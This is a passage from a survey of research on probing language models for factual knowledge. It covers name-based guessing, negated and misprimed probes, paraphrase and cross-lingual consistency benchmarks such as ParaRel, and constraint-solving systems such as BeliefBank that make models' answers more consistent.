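Handwritten prompts avoid this training problem, but the subject's name can also suggest the answer. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) report that BERT-base correctly gave French as the language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. They compare this to a quiz contestant who scores 50% on the same two questions, but whose wrong answer makes us doubt that they knew the right one. BERT-base also gave Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, who were both French-speaking.

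Poerner and colleagues made a harder version of LAMA by deleting questions whose answers could be guessed from a name. First, they removed every fact whose answer appears in the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This removed 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. For facts about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth or death, they then asked BERT about each part of the name, for instance "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". They deleted the original question if its right answer was among BERT's top three predictions.

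BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after the second. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT in which they replaced each subject's name in the input with a vector for that particular person or thing, learned separately from Wikipedia's text and links. This version scored 29.1% on the original questions and 28.2% on those that remained, so the remaining questions were not much harder for a system that couldn't use the name. The comparison doesn't show which of BERT's answers to the deleted questions were guesses and which were facts it had stored.

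Prompt search still helps on this harder set. On its T-REx facts, BERT-base scored 21.8% with handwritten prompts, below the 23.8% from always choosing the most common answer. OptiPrompt raised BERT-base's score to 38.4%, though it can still learn common answers from its training facts.

### Prompts that determine the answer

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested how much BERT's answers depend on the subject in the prompt. They built a new set of facts for the 41 relations in LAMA's T-REx part, making every answer to a relation equally common. BERT-large's score dropped from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new set. BERT gave much the same mix of answers to both sets, although the correct answers were distributed very differently. The five most common correct answers per relation covered 48% of LAMA's facts and only 8% of the new ones, but BERT's five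 most common predictions made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on the new set.

The drop may also occur because an even distribution of answers includes more rare places, and BERT-large does worse when an object is rare in its training text. But Cao and colleagues also removed the subject from the query, leaving "___ was born in ___", and compared the probabilities for the second blank with BERT's predictions when the subject was present. The two correlated at above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. The researchers call this behavior "guided guessing", in which the prompt suggests a range of answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

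This also casts doubt on some of the improved prompts. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11.0%, while the mined prompt "[X] was born in [Y]" scored 40.3%. The second prompt is about birthplace, but its usual answers happen to match LAMA's. In general, prompts scored better when the answers they produced without a subject were distributed more like the test answers. I would not attribute every gain to this, though.

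The handwritten prompt "[X] is [Y] citizen" scored 0% because "Danish" fits the blank rather than "Denmark", so almost any grammatical alternative would have scored higher.

Solved examples in the prompt can mislead a tester in a similar way. Cao and colleagues found that adding "Obama was born in Hawaii" before a question about someone else's birthplace mainly helped BERT answer with a place, but didn't help it choose the right one.

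If the prompt and the name both suggest answers, they presumably do so because of word patterns in the training text. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tested three such patterns in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. A model might repeat the object from a sentence it has memorized, choose the object that appears most often with the prompt's wording, or choose the one that appears most often with the subject. In the last case, it might answer "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born, because the two names often appear together.

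A correlation between these counts and a model's answers wouldn't prove that the counts cause the answers. True facts also tend to produce high counts, for example. The cleanest test would be to change the training text and retrain the model, but this is very expensive. Elazar and colleagues instead estimated the effect from existing data with a standard formula from causal inference:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z = z)\,P(Z = z)$$

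Here $X$ is the pattern in the text, $Y$ is whether the model gives the answer that this pattern predicts, and $Z$ is the set of other factors that could influence both. The formula compares cases with the same value of $Z$, then averages over the values of $Z$. Elazar and colleagues found significant effects for the patterns they tested across 32 models. The result depends on whether they identified the right factors, which they chose using a causal diagram they drew themselves. They note that relying on such patterns is reasonable when a model has never encountered the fact and has to guess. In their test, though, the facts came from a knowledge base based on Wikipedia, and the models' training text included Wikipedia.

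### "Birds cannot ___"

If a model mostly matches names and wording, a small word that reverses the meaning of a sentence may make little difference to its answer. Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested this in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* by inserting negations by hand into LAMA's templates and questions, so that "Birds can ___" became "Birds cannot ___". They gave the resulting 42,867 negated sentences to two versions of BERT, two of ELMo, and Transformer-XL.

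BERT-large's top three completions were "fly", "sing" and "talk" for "Birds can ___", and "fly", "sing" and "speak" for "Birds cannot ___". The log probability of "fly" rose from −0.5 with "can" to −0.3 with "cannot", or from about 61% to 74% if these are natural logarithms. BERT-large also completed both "Marcel Oopa died in the city of ___" and "Marcel Oopa did not die in the city of ___" with "Paris".

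On T-REx's many-to-one relations, BERT-large's first choice was the same with and without the negation in 45% of cases. For the version of ELMo trained on 5.5 billion tokens, the figure was 89%. Kassner and Schütze also measured the correlation between the full rankings of possible answers, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. For BERT-large on these relations, it was 0.85. Rankings might be similar just because both sentences need the same type of answer, such as a city, so they also tested changing the subject, as from "Einstein was born in ___" to "Newton was born in ___". In most categories, changing the subject altered the ranking significantly more than adding "not" did.

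BERT did handle some negations sensibly. After "The capital of [X] is not", its top choices were words such as "listed" and "known", which are more natural there than the name of a city. So for capitals and similar one-to-one relations, its first choices for the original and negated statements matched only 23% of the time.

One possible explanation is that negated sentences are rare in ordinary text. Kassner and Schütze therefore trained a new BERT-base on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, such as "$x$ is good" and "$x$ is not bad". The language had 200 subjects in ten groups, and all members of a group had the same properties. The training text contained both kinds of sentence for 70% of the subjects and only one kind for the rest, so the model had to infer the other. Accuracy was about 90% on sentences from training but only 20% on the ones it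 had to infer, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. When they then fine-tuned the model to classify sentences as true or false, it got all of them right, which shows that it could learn negation from labelled examples even though it hadn't learned it from predicting missing words.

### "Talk? Birds can ___"

In their other test, Kassner and Schütze borrowed priming from psychology, where one stimulus affects the response to the next. They put a wrong answer and a question mark, together called a misprime, before queries that BERT-large had answered correctly. A person would ignore the extra word, but BERT-large completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk", and "fly" fell to second place.

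They varied the misprime to see what made it effective. For "Munich is located in ___", the misprime was a random word, a correct answer to another question about the same relation, or a wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly. In a fourth version, they put 20 neutral sentences, such as "Good to know", between the highly ranked wrong answer and the query. The table gives the share of BERT-large's originally correct answers that became wrong after mispriming.

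| Misprime (answers lost, %) | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Place of birth (Google-RE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word ("Dinosaurs?") | 12.7 | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| Answer to another question ("Somalia?") | 20.6 | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| Highly ranked wrong answer ("Prussia?") | 30.1 | 59.9 | 99.5 |
| The same, 20 sentences earlier | 28.1 | 41.2 | 98.4 |

The results with random words show that an odd word at the start isn't enough to explain the losses. The test is deliberately hard because the effective misprimes were words that BERT already rated as plausible. With these misprimes, BERT-large got almost every birthplace wrong that it had previously got right, even when the wrong city came 20 sentences earlier. It lost far fewer capitals and other one-to-one facts, which are also the hardest to guess. Misprimes can also occur in natural-looking sentences. BERT completed "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played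 a role in the conquest of ___" with "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem".

Kassner and Schütze concluded that BERT's answers come closer to shallow pattern matching than to recall. They also noted that LAMA doesn't let a model decline to answer, and that no single probability threshold would separate BERT's valid answers from its false completions of negated sentences.

### Training on negated statements

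Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, tried to correct the negation problem with further training. They wrote a program that negates Wikipedia sentences using their grammatical structure, and a native speaker judged 94 of 100 sampled negations to be correct. A negated sentence is not necessarily false, so each training example also includes the original as a reference. In one example, the model receives "Humans have a rational soul" followed by "Humans do not have a rational ___". If the first sentence is true, "soul" is wrong in the second. The training penalizes the probability $p$ that the model gives this word, with the loss

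$$L = -\log(1 - p)$$

This loss is close to zero when $p$ is small and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. To stop the model from avoiding the original answers everywhere, Hosseini and colleagues mixed in examples where the second sentence repeats the first without a negation, and trained the model to keep its original predictions on them.

They then counted how often BERT-base's first choice for a negated LAMA query was the correct answer to the original query. Averaged over LAMA's four sources, this error rate fell from about 9% to 4%, although the model had not trained on any LAMA queries. Scores on the original queries hardly changed. The model now completed "iOS is not developed by ___" with "Microsoft" instead of "Apple", and "Charles Nodier did not die in ___" with "vain" instead of "Paris".

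The average understates the problem, because a model that rarely gets the original right also rarely makes this error. On T-REx, by far the largest source, BERT-base's top answer was the correct object for 29.1% of the original queries and the same object, now wrong, for 21.4% of the negated ones. After the training, the figures were 29.3% and 11.9%, so the model still often gave the same answer to both. The training helped other tasks unevenly. When questions containing negation asked whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 74.5% on a small dataset, but by less than two points on two large ones. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on the large datasets made the model forget what it had learned about negation.

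All these negation results come from models released in 2018 and 2019. They show that a model can score well on LAMA while largely ignoring the word "not", but they don't show how often current chatbots make this mistake.

### How much a correct completion proves

How strongly a correct answer supports the claim that a model has stored a fact depends on how easily it could have guessed. Suppose again that a model recalls a share $s$ of the facts in a relation and guesses the others with success rate $g$. If recall always leads to the right answer, the share of correct answers that come from recall is

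$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)g}$$

Suppose $s = 0.3$. For LAMA's questions about continents, always answering "Antarctica" gives $g = 0.72$, so only 37% of the correct answers would come from recall. For one-to-one relations, such as capitals, a fixed guess gives $g = 0.018$, so 96% would come from recall. Correct answers are therefore much stronger evidence that BERT knows capitals than that it knows continents. A tester can reduce $g$ by making all answers equally common, as Cao and colleagues did and BEAR later did, or by removing subjects whose names suggest the answer.

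Even then, a correct completion shows only that the model can produce the right object for this subject in this sentence. BERT's answer about Marcel Oopa shows that it associated him with Paris, but not that it represented him as having died there, since it gave the same answer when the sentence denied it. On the more demanding definition of belief that Fierro and colleagues formalize, BERT would also have to reject what is incompatible with the fact. A wrong completion shows even less, since BERT's 0% on "[X] is [Y] citizen" was due to the wording. With a better sentence, it got more than 40% of the same facts right.

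## Asking for the same fact in different words

Researchers searching for the best prompt keep the wording that works and discard the rest. The discarded wordings are informative too. If a model gives the right birthplace for one sentence and a wrong one for its paraphrase, a user who sees only one answer can't tell whether it is right. For their 2021 paper on consistency, Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 of LAMA's T-REx relations. Each relation has between 2 and 20 patterns that ask for the same fact, with an average of almost nine.

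### How ParaRel works

Elazar and colleagues started with LAMA's single template for each relation. They added the real paraphrases from a set of prompts that Jiang and colleagues had collected automatically. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both names in a known triple, extracted patterns from them by hand, and wrote some more. Two other experts corrected the list and dropped any pattern they couldn't agree on.

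A bad paraphrase would make a model look inconsistent when it had answered a different question. To check for bad paraphrases, graduate students compared new patterns with LAMA's originals, without knowing which pairs were controls taken from different relations. Their judgments matched the expected label for 95.5% of 156 supposed paraphrases and 98.3% of 61 controls.

The model chooses only among the objects that the knowledge base lists for the relation. Only 31 of the 38 relations count towards consistency, because the other seven allow several right answers, such as the countries that border Albania.

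Suppose a relation has a set of facts $D$ and $n$ wordings, of which the first is LAMA's. Let $a_i(d)$ be the model's answer for fact $d$ under wording $i$, and $o_d$ the right answer. The three scores are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \mathbf{1}[a_1(d) = o_d]$$

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[a_i(d) = a_j(d)]$$

$$\text{accuracy under every wording} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i(d) = o_d]$$

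For example, the imaginary model placed Marta Velden's death in Ghent under the first wording and in Antwerp under the other three. On that fact, it scores 100% for accuracy, 50% for consistency and 0% for being accurate under all four wordings.

Averaged over relations, BERT-large scored 48.1% for accuracy, 61.1% for consistency and 29.5% for accuracy under every wording. The last two scores were the highest among seven models. A model that gave one answer to seven of nine wordings and a different answer to the other two would score about 61% for consistency, because 22 of the 36 pairs of wordings would agree.

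BERT-large found the right answer for 65.7% of the facts with at least one wording, 48.1% with LAMA's wording and 29.5% with every wording. The share of facts it "knows" therefore depends on which of these a tester requires. The highest figure is generous, since a model that gives several different answers from a short list has several chances to hit the right one.

### A perfectly consistent guesser

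Elazar and colleagues also scored a baseline that always gives the most common object for the relation. It ignores the subject and the wording, so it is 100% consistent, but its accuracy is 23.1%. A high consistency score is therefore no evidence that the answers are true.

The baseline also does surprisingly well on the strictest score, which counts a fact only if the answer is right under every wording. It gets the same 23.1% of facts right, more than RoBERTa-large (22.5%) and not far below BERT-large. An answer can be correct under every paraphrase and still be a guess, if the guess doesn't depend on the wording. LAMA's continent questions have the same problem, because a fixed answer of "Antarctica" is often correct.

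Elazar and colleagues tested versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text. The version trained on a million tokens was more consistent than the one trained on 100 million (37.1% against 31.5%), but only about half as accurate (11.2% against 22.1%). It was also a smaller model, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for these differences.

Accuracy and consistency tended to rise together across the relations in ParaRel, with a correlation between 0.67 and 0.82 depending on the model. BERT-large's answers agreed on 65.2% of paraphrase pairs for facts that it got right at least once, and on 48.1% for facts that it never got right. The real difference may be larger, because when the model's answers about a fact vary a lot, one of them is more likely to be right by chance, which puts that fact in the first group.

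### Where the answers diverge

Consistency varied widely by the type of fact. BERT-large was 92% consistent on capitals but only 44% on which company or person owns something. Small changes in wording caused some of its failures. It named Nissan as the maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss when the sentence used "is produced by", but Renault when it used "is created by". It gave the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw as Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg, depending on the sentence. It was consistent but wrong about Yahoo! Messenger, naming Microsoft as the developer all three times even though the product's name contains the right answer.

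To isolate the effect of grammar, Elazar and colleagues compared patterns that use the same vocabulary but connect subject and object through a different grammatical structure. BERT-large's answers matched on 67.5% of these pairs. When the structure was also the same and only details such as tense or word order differed, the answers matched on 78.7%. These figures come from subsets of the patterns and aren't comparable with the overall 61.1%, but they show that changing the tense or word order can change the model's answer.

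Elazar and colleagues also examined BERT's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a sentence. They took the last layer's activations at the blank and clustered them with an algorithm. The clusters mostly followed the wording, so "The capital of France is ___" was closer to the same sentence about another country than to a paraphrase about France. If the activations mainly represented the fact, sentences about France would have clustered together however they were worded.

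This explanation for the inconsistency is poorly supported. The clustering appeared even for capitals, where BERT-large is highly consistent, and in nearly all the models its strength had almost no correlation with consistency. Most of what the activations represent at that point apparently has little to do with which answer the model gives.

### Asking in other languages

Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, translated ParaRel's patterns into 45 other languages with five translation systems, and native speakers reviewed samples in 11 of them. They measured consistency within each language for mBERT and XLM-R, the multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and both averaged 43%. In English, mBERT scored 53%, the same as ordinary BERT in this setup, so training on a hundred languages had not made it less consistent in English.

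Part of the gap may come from the translations. The reviewers rejected about 16% of the patterns they examined and amended another 20%, but correcting these changed the scores by at most a point or two. Removing the full stop from every sentence had a bigger effect, raising mBERT's consistency in Chinese from 46% to 51% and lowering it in Japanese from 55% to 52%.

In Japanese, for example, mBERT gave matching answers to 52% of paraphrase pairs, almost as many as in English, but its accuracy was only 15%. It often gave the same common word whatever the paraphrase, and its answers were both matching and correct for only 10% of pairs.

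A model can also be consistent within two languages and still disagree between them. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, measured this with a score called RankC, which compares how a model ranks the same candidate answers in two languages. Suppose there are $N$ candidates, and let $O_j$ be the share of the top $j$ candidates that the two rankings have in common. The score for one question is

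$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,O_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

With ten candidates, agreement on the top answer gets a weight of about 0.63, overlap between the top two gets 0.23, and the remaining weights quickly become negligible. If a model ranks Apple first and Google second for "Steve Jobs worked for ___" in English, but swaps them in Spanish and keeps the other candidates in the same order, the score is about 0.37. As in ParaRel, the score doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

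Qi and colleagues found that average RankC over 17 languages was low for every model they tested and lowest for BLOOM-3b, at 25%. Agreement was higher between languages that share a script, such as English, Spanish and Vietnamese, and between Russian and Ukrainian, which are also closely related. A BLOOM model with five times as many parameters was more accurate (about 26% against 21%), but its RankC was only two points higher.

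Qi and colleagues also edited a model's parameters to insert a small number of new facts in English. The facts carried over only to languages that agreed closely with English, as measured by RankC. This suggests that the model uses some of the same stored information for English and those languages, and stores information more separately for the others.

Low accuracy in one language also limits how often a model can answer correctly in both of two languages. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) used the translated ParaRel facts to test mT5, a multilingual relative of T5, which got 40.0% right in English and 8.7% in Japanese. If both scores came from the same set of facts, mT5 could be right in both languages on at most 8.7% of them.

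### Larger models and models that look things up

Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*, returned to English and tested whether bigger models or access to documents would solve the inconsistency problem. They first cleaned up ParaRel, which, for example, listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD. Almost a third of its entries for official languages were duplicates. The cleaned version had 30 relations and 21,830 facts.

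They tested LLaMA, a family of left-to-right models from Meta, and Atlas, a much smaller model that reads 20 retrieved passages before it answers. Atlas-base has 330 million parameters, slightly fewer than BERT-large.

| Model (%) | Accuracy | Consistency | Accuracy under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48 | 60 | 29 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 67 | 67 | 36 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 75 | 71 | 43 |
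| Atlas-base without passages | 41 | 60 | 24 |
| Atlas-base | 80 | 74 | 42 |
| Atlas-large | 81 | 77 | 47 |

Each doubling of LLaMA's size added only about one point of consistency. Retrieval helped far more, and Atlas-base, which uses it, was slightly more consistent than the largest LLaMA. Hagström and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the models were trained on different text and Atlas was never trained to work without retrieved passages.

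Accuracy on a single wording rose much faster than accuracy on every wording of the same fact. When a model had to get every wording right, accuracy fell by 19 points for BERT-large, 32 for the largest LLaMA and 38 for Atlas-base. LLaMA and Atlas had learned many more facts than BERT, or could find them, but a large share of their correct answers still failed under at least one other wording.

Some of those failures come from flaws in the test. A few templates produce awkward sentences, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and the answer list for birthplaces contains both Glasgow and Scotland, which are compatible but count as a mismatch. Hagström and colleagues found that such flaws affected the consistency of every model they tested. The flaws especially affect the strictest score, because a model can lose credit for a whole fact over one awkward template.

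Atlas's search could be another source of inconsistency, because it may retrieve different passages for different wordings. On average, two paraphrases shared about half their passages. Hagström and colleagues therefore gave Atlas-base the same relevant passages for every wording of a fact. Consistency rose from 74% to 79%, so more than a fifth of the pairs still disagreed even with identical passages. When the identical passages were about a different subject, consistency fell to 61%, roughly what Atlas scored with no passages.

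### When answers are whole sentences

ParaRel can compare answers letter by letter because they come from a fixed list. A chatbot might answer one wording with "in early January" and another with "at perihelion, around 3 January", and somebody or something has to decide whether these agree. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, replaced the exact match with a similarity function $s$. For $n$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to paraphrases of one question, semantic consistency is

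$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} s(y_i, y_j)$$

The sum counts each pair in both directions because some measures of similarity aren't symmetric. "She died in Ghent" implies "She died in Belgium", but not the other way round.

They used GPT-4 to write four paraphrases of each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and compared three choices of $s$: a classifier that detects whether one answer implies the other (entailment), a classifier that detects paraphrases, and Rouge-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. GPT-4's answers scored 48.2% on entailment, 66.4% on the paraphrase classifier and 48.1% on Rouge-L. Llama 3 70B's scored 27.5%, 44.0% and 36.6%.

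A semantic consistency score therefore means little unless the reader knows who or what judged the answers. In a comparison of measures, three volunteers each labelled 100 pairs of answers from an older OpenAI model. Entailment had the highest correlation with their labels, at 0.73, compared with 0.55 for the paraphrase classifier and 0.26 for Rouge-L. Rouge-L measures word overlap, which is a poor guide to consistency because changing a single word can make two answers contradict each other. Semantic entropy, a method for estimating a model's uncertainty, also uses entailment to group repeated answers to a single question.

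Some disagreements in this test were factual contradictions. Llama 2 7B correctly answered that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January. When the question used "nearest" instead of "closest", it answered that this happens at aphelion, around 4 July, when the Earth is farthest away.

### How far has the problem shrunk?

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and six sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, on ordinary paraphrases. Two automatic filters checked the paraphrases for changes in meaning, and human annotators agreed with the filters on 92–98% of a sample. Each model answered in its own words, and a grader marked the answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The models always produced their most probable output, so random sampling could not explain differences between a model's answers.

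On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording and an average of 37.4% across all wordings. But on 29.7% of the questions, the grade for its answer changed with the wording. For the older GPT-3.5, the grade changed on 39.8%. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 21.0% for GPT-4.1 and 30.8% for GPT-3.5. These figures probably understate the inconsistency, because two different wrong answers are both graded "incorrect" and so count as agreement.

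Average accuracy can completely hide inconsistency across wordings. Faghih and colleagues graded the small model Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA questions in two ways: by its answer to the original wording, and by its most common grade across all wordings. It scored 16.9% both ways, yet the two grades differed for 23.1% of the questions, with gains and losses cancelling out. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent, as were models that reasoned at length before answering, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency.

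A model can also be consistent without being accurate if it declines to answer most questions. Llama 3.1 8B varied on only 4.2% of the SimpleQA questions, one of the lowest rates in the study, but it declined to answer about 95% of them and got around 1% right.

Faghih and colleagues take a correct answer to any paraphrase of a question as a sign that the model knows the fact but can't reliably retrieve it. They tried to recover this knowledge by having models paraphrase a question before answering it, and six of seven models then gave more correct answers. For GPT-3.5, however, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while incorrect ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, mostly because it guessed at questions it had previously declined to answer. GPT-4.1 is better evidence for their view because its correct answers rose by 2.4 points with hardly any more errors.

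Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models, including GPT-5, much more harshly in *Hallucination-R1*. They trained a small model to write paraphrases and rewarded it when a paraphrase kept the meaning but made another model answer wrongly. The table shows how often models that had answered the original question correctly got at least one of five such paraphrases wrong.

| Correct answers lost (%) | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
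|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1 | 80.9 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.4 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 14.6 |

With a single paraphrase, GPT-5 lost 6–10% of its correct answers. These figures are close to the worst case and depend on the model that writes the paraphrases. When Yu and colleagues used a smaller version of their paraphrasing model, DeepSeek-R1's loss on TruthfulQA fell from 55.2% to 33.5%, while GPT-5's fell only to 11.9%. Language models also judged whether the meaning had stayed the same and whether the answers were right, so some of the recorded failures may be judging errors. In others, the original correct answer may have been a lucky guess.

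As a rough comparison, BERT-large's scores of 48.1% and 29.5% imply that, of the facts it got right with LAMA's wording, it got about 39% wrong with at least one other wording. GPT-5 lost 15–26% on paraphrases designed to cause errors, and it answered without a list to choose from. The problem is therefore considerably smaller for GPT-5 than for BERT-large, but DeepSeek-R1's results show that this isn't true of every recent model.

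Other tests of recent models change something besides the wording of the question. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports that both models were highly consistent under different reasoning instructions, but it used only 15 questions, all about bird flu. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared the facts that models gave to people from different demographic groups. Grok-4, Grok-3 and GPT-5 were the most consistent, but newer models weren't reliably more consistent than older ones. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below Claude Haiku 3.5.

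Even identical prompts can produce different answers when a model samples its output at random. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions to five models ten times each and counted a question as consistently answered if the average entailment score between the answers was above 0.5. GPT 5.5 met this fairly lenient standard on 97.0% of the questions and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. In one run, Claude 4.7 answered that HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, guarantees both encryption and a check of the site's domain, but in another it answered that HTTPS guarantees only encryption.

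As models become more stable, a larger share of their remaining errors may be stable too. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) had models answer questions from the American law school admission test five times and took a majority vote. The test measures reasoning rather than recall, but the results show that repetition fixes only some errors. On one official test with 77 questions, the vote corrected neither of GPT-5's two errors. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, it corrected 18 of about 28 errors and left the other ten.

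## Contradictions between logically related answers

Paraphrase tests check whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, but not whether that answer is consistent with its other answers. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) give the example of Macaw, a question-answering model that answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?"

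Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Position* that any relation between two inputs, whether they are paraphrases or logically related questions, must have a corresponding relation between the outputs. For example, if two statements contradict each other, a model that affirms one should deny the other. A tester can apply this rule without an answer key, because at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. However, a person or a system has to identify how the questions are logically related.

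### BeliefBank

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, supplied these relations by hand. They left Macaw itself unchanged and stored its answers in a separate memory, where another program could revise them. The system works in four steps:

1. Macaw answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is a poodle a dog?", and the system stores each answer with Macaw's confidence in it, a number from 0 to 1.
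2. Constraints link the stored statements. Some are implications ("if X is a dog, X has a tail") and some are exclusions ("if X is a dog, X is not a bird"). Each has a penalty for breaking it.
3. A solver searches for the cheapest set of true-or-false labels. Flipping an answer costs Macaw's confidence in it, and breaking a constraint costs the penalty.
4. When a new question arrives, the system puts three stored statements about the same animal or plant in front of it, preferring those that a yes or a no would contradict most strongly.

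The solver minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{i\ \text{flipped}} w_i + \sum_{c\ \text{broken}} w_c$$

where $w_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, $w_c$ is the penalty for constraint $c$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the model's answers count against the constraints.

Macaw, for example, classed a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. Suppose it affirmed "a pine is a tree" with confidence 0.9, "a pine is a plant" with 0.7 and "a pine is a vertebrate" with 0.8 (these numbers are invented). One constraint, with a penalty of 0.8, says that trees are plants. Two more, with a penalty of 1.0 each, say that plants aren't vertebrates and that vertebrates aren't plants. With $\lambda = 1$, the four cheapest options are:

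| Option | Cost of flips | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject "vertebrate" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Reject "plant" | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Reject "tree" and "plant" | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Reject "tree" and "vertebrate" | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |

Keeping all three answers would incur a penalty of 2.0 because it breaks both exclusions. The solver therefore rejects "vertebrate", although Macaw gave it a higher confidence than "plant". Without the statement about trees, the penalty for rejecting "plant" would have been only 0.7, and the solver would have made the wrong correction.

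Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfy. A constraint applies if the system accepts its "if" part. In the pine example, all three constraints apply at first and the answers satisfy one. After the correction, two apply and the answers satisfy both.

The test set had 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. The solver raised F1 from 69.3% to 85.8% and consistency from 72.5% to 96.0%. Feeding stored statements back as context, without the solver, gave an F1 of 79.5% and consistency of 81.0%. Using both gave 86.6% and 97.0%. Macaw's main fault was answering yes too often, even to false statements such as "A poodle is a bathroom." It affirmed about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it affirmed were true.

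The gain in F1 probably overstates how much the method helps. Kassner and colleagues labelled some statements by hand and used the constraints to infer the labels of others, so the solver applied the same constraints that had helped produce the labels it was scored against.

Both mechanisms can also spread errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because several weak constraints added up, including ones about catching mice and having tails. Feedback corrected Macaw's answer that swallows have gills by adding to the context that swallows are not fish. But when the context contained its earlier mistake "A poodle is not a mammal", Macaw no longer answered that a poodle is a dog.

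### Constraints that nobody has to write

Writing constraints by hand is practical for animals and plants but not for everything a chatbot might discuss. Mitchell and colleagues' system, ConCoRD, gets them from an inference model, which classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In the paper's example, a model's top answer for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan is "Tbilisi". The inference model detects a conflict, and the solver switches the second answer to the model's next choice, "Kabul". A tuned setting determines how much weight the inference model gets relative to the original one.

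*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system in which the language model writes its own constraints. When asked whether giraffes give live birth, the model generates the reasons that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. The system then asks the model whether each reason is true and whether the reasons imply the conclusion. It repeats this process for the reasons and adds the negation of each statement, producing more than 350 statements and rules per question on average. A solver then finds the way to remove the conflicts that has the lowest total penalty.

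| System | Source of constraints | Accuracy measure (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, with feedback | People | 69.3 → 86.6 (F1) | 72.5 → 97.0 |
| ConCoRD, Macaw-Large | Inference model | 83.1 → 91.4 (F1) | 83.5 → 92.0 |
| REFLEX, science questions | The model itself | 79.4 → 79.9 (correct) | 87.0 → 96.1 |

These gains aren't directly comparable. BeliefBank and ConCoRD used the same collection of facts and size of Macaw but reported very different starting scores, and REFLEX answered multiple-choice questions. Mitchell and colleagues made a fairer comparison by also running ConCoRD with BeliefBank's handwritten constraints. These gave slightly higher consistency (93.4%) but lower F1 (86.2%) than the inferred constraints. The inferred constraints may have produced a higher F1 because ConCoRD discards low-confidence ones. On harder questions from Natural Questions, where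 ConCoRD checked candidate answers against a relevant sentence, F1 rose by only one or two points.

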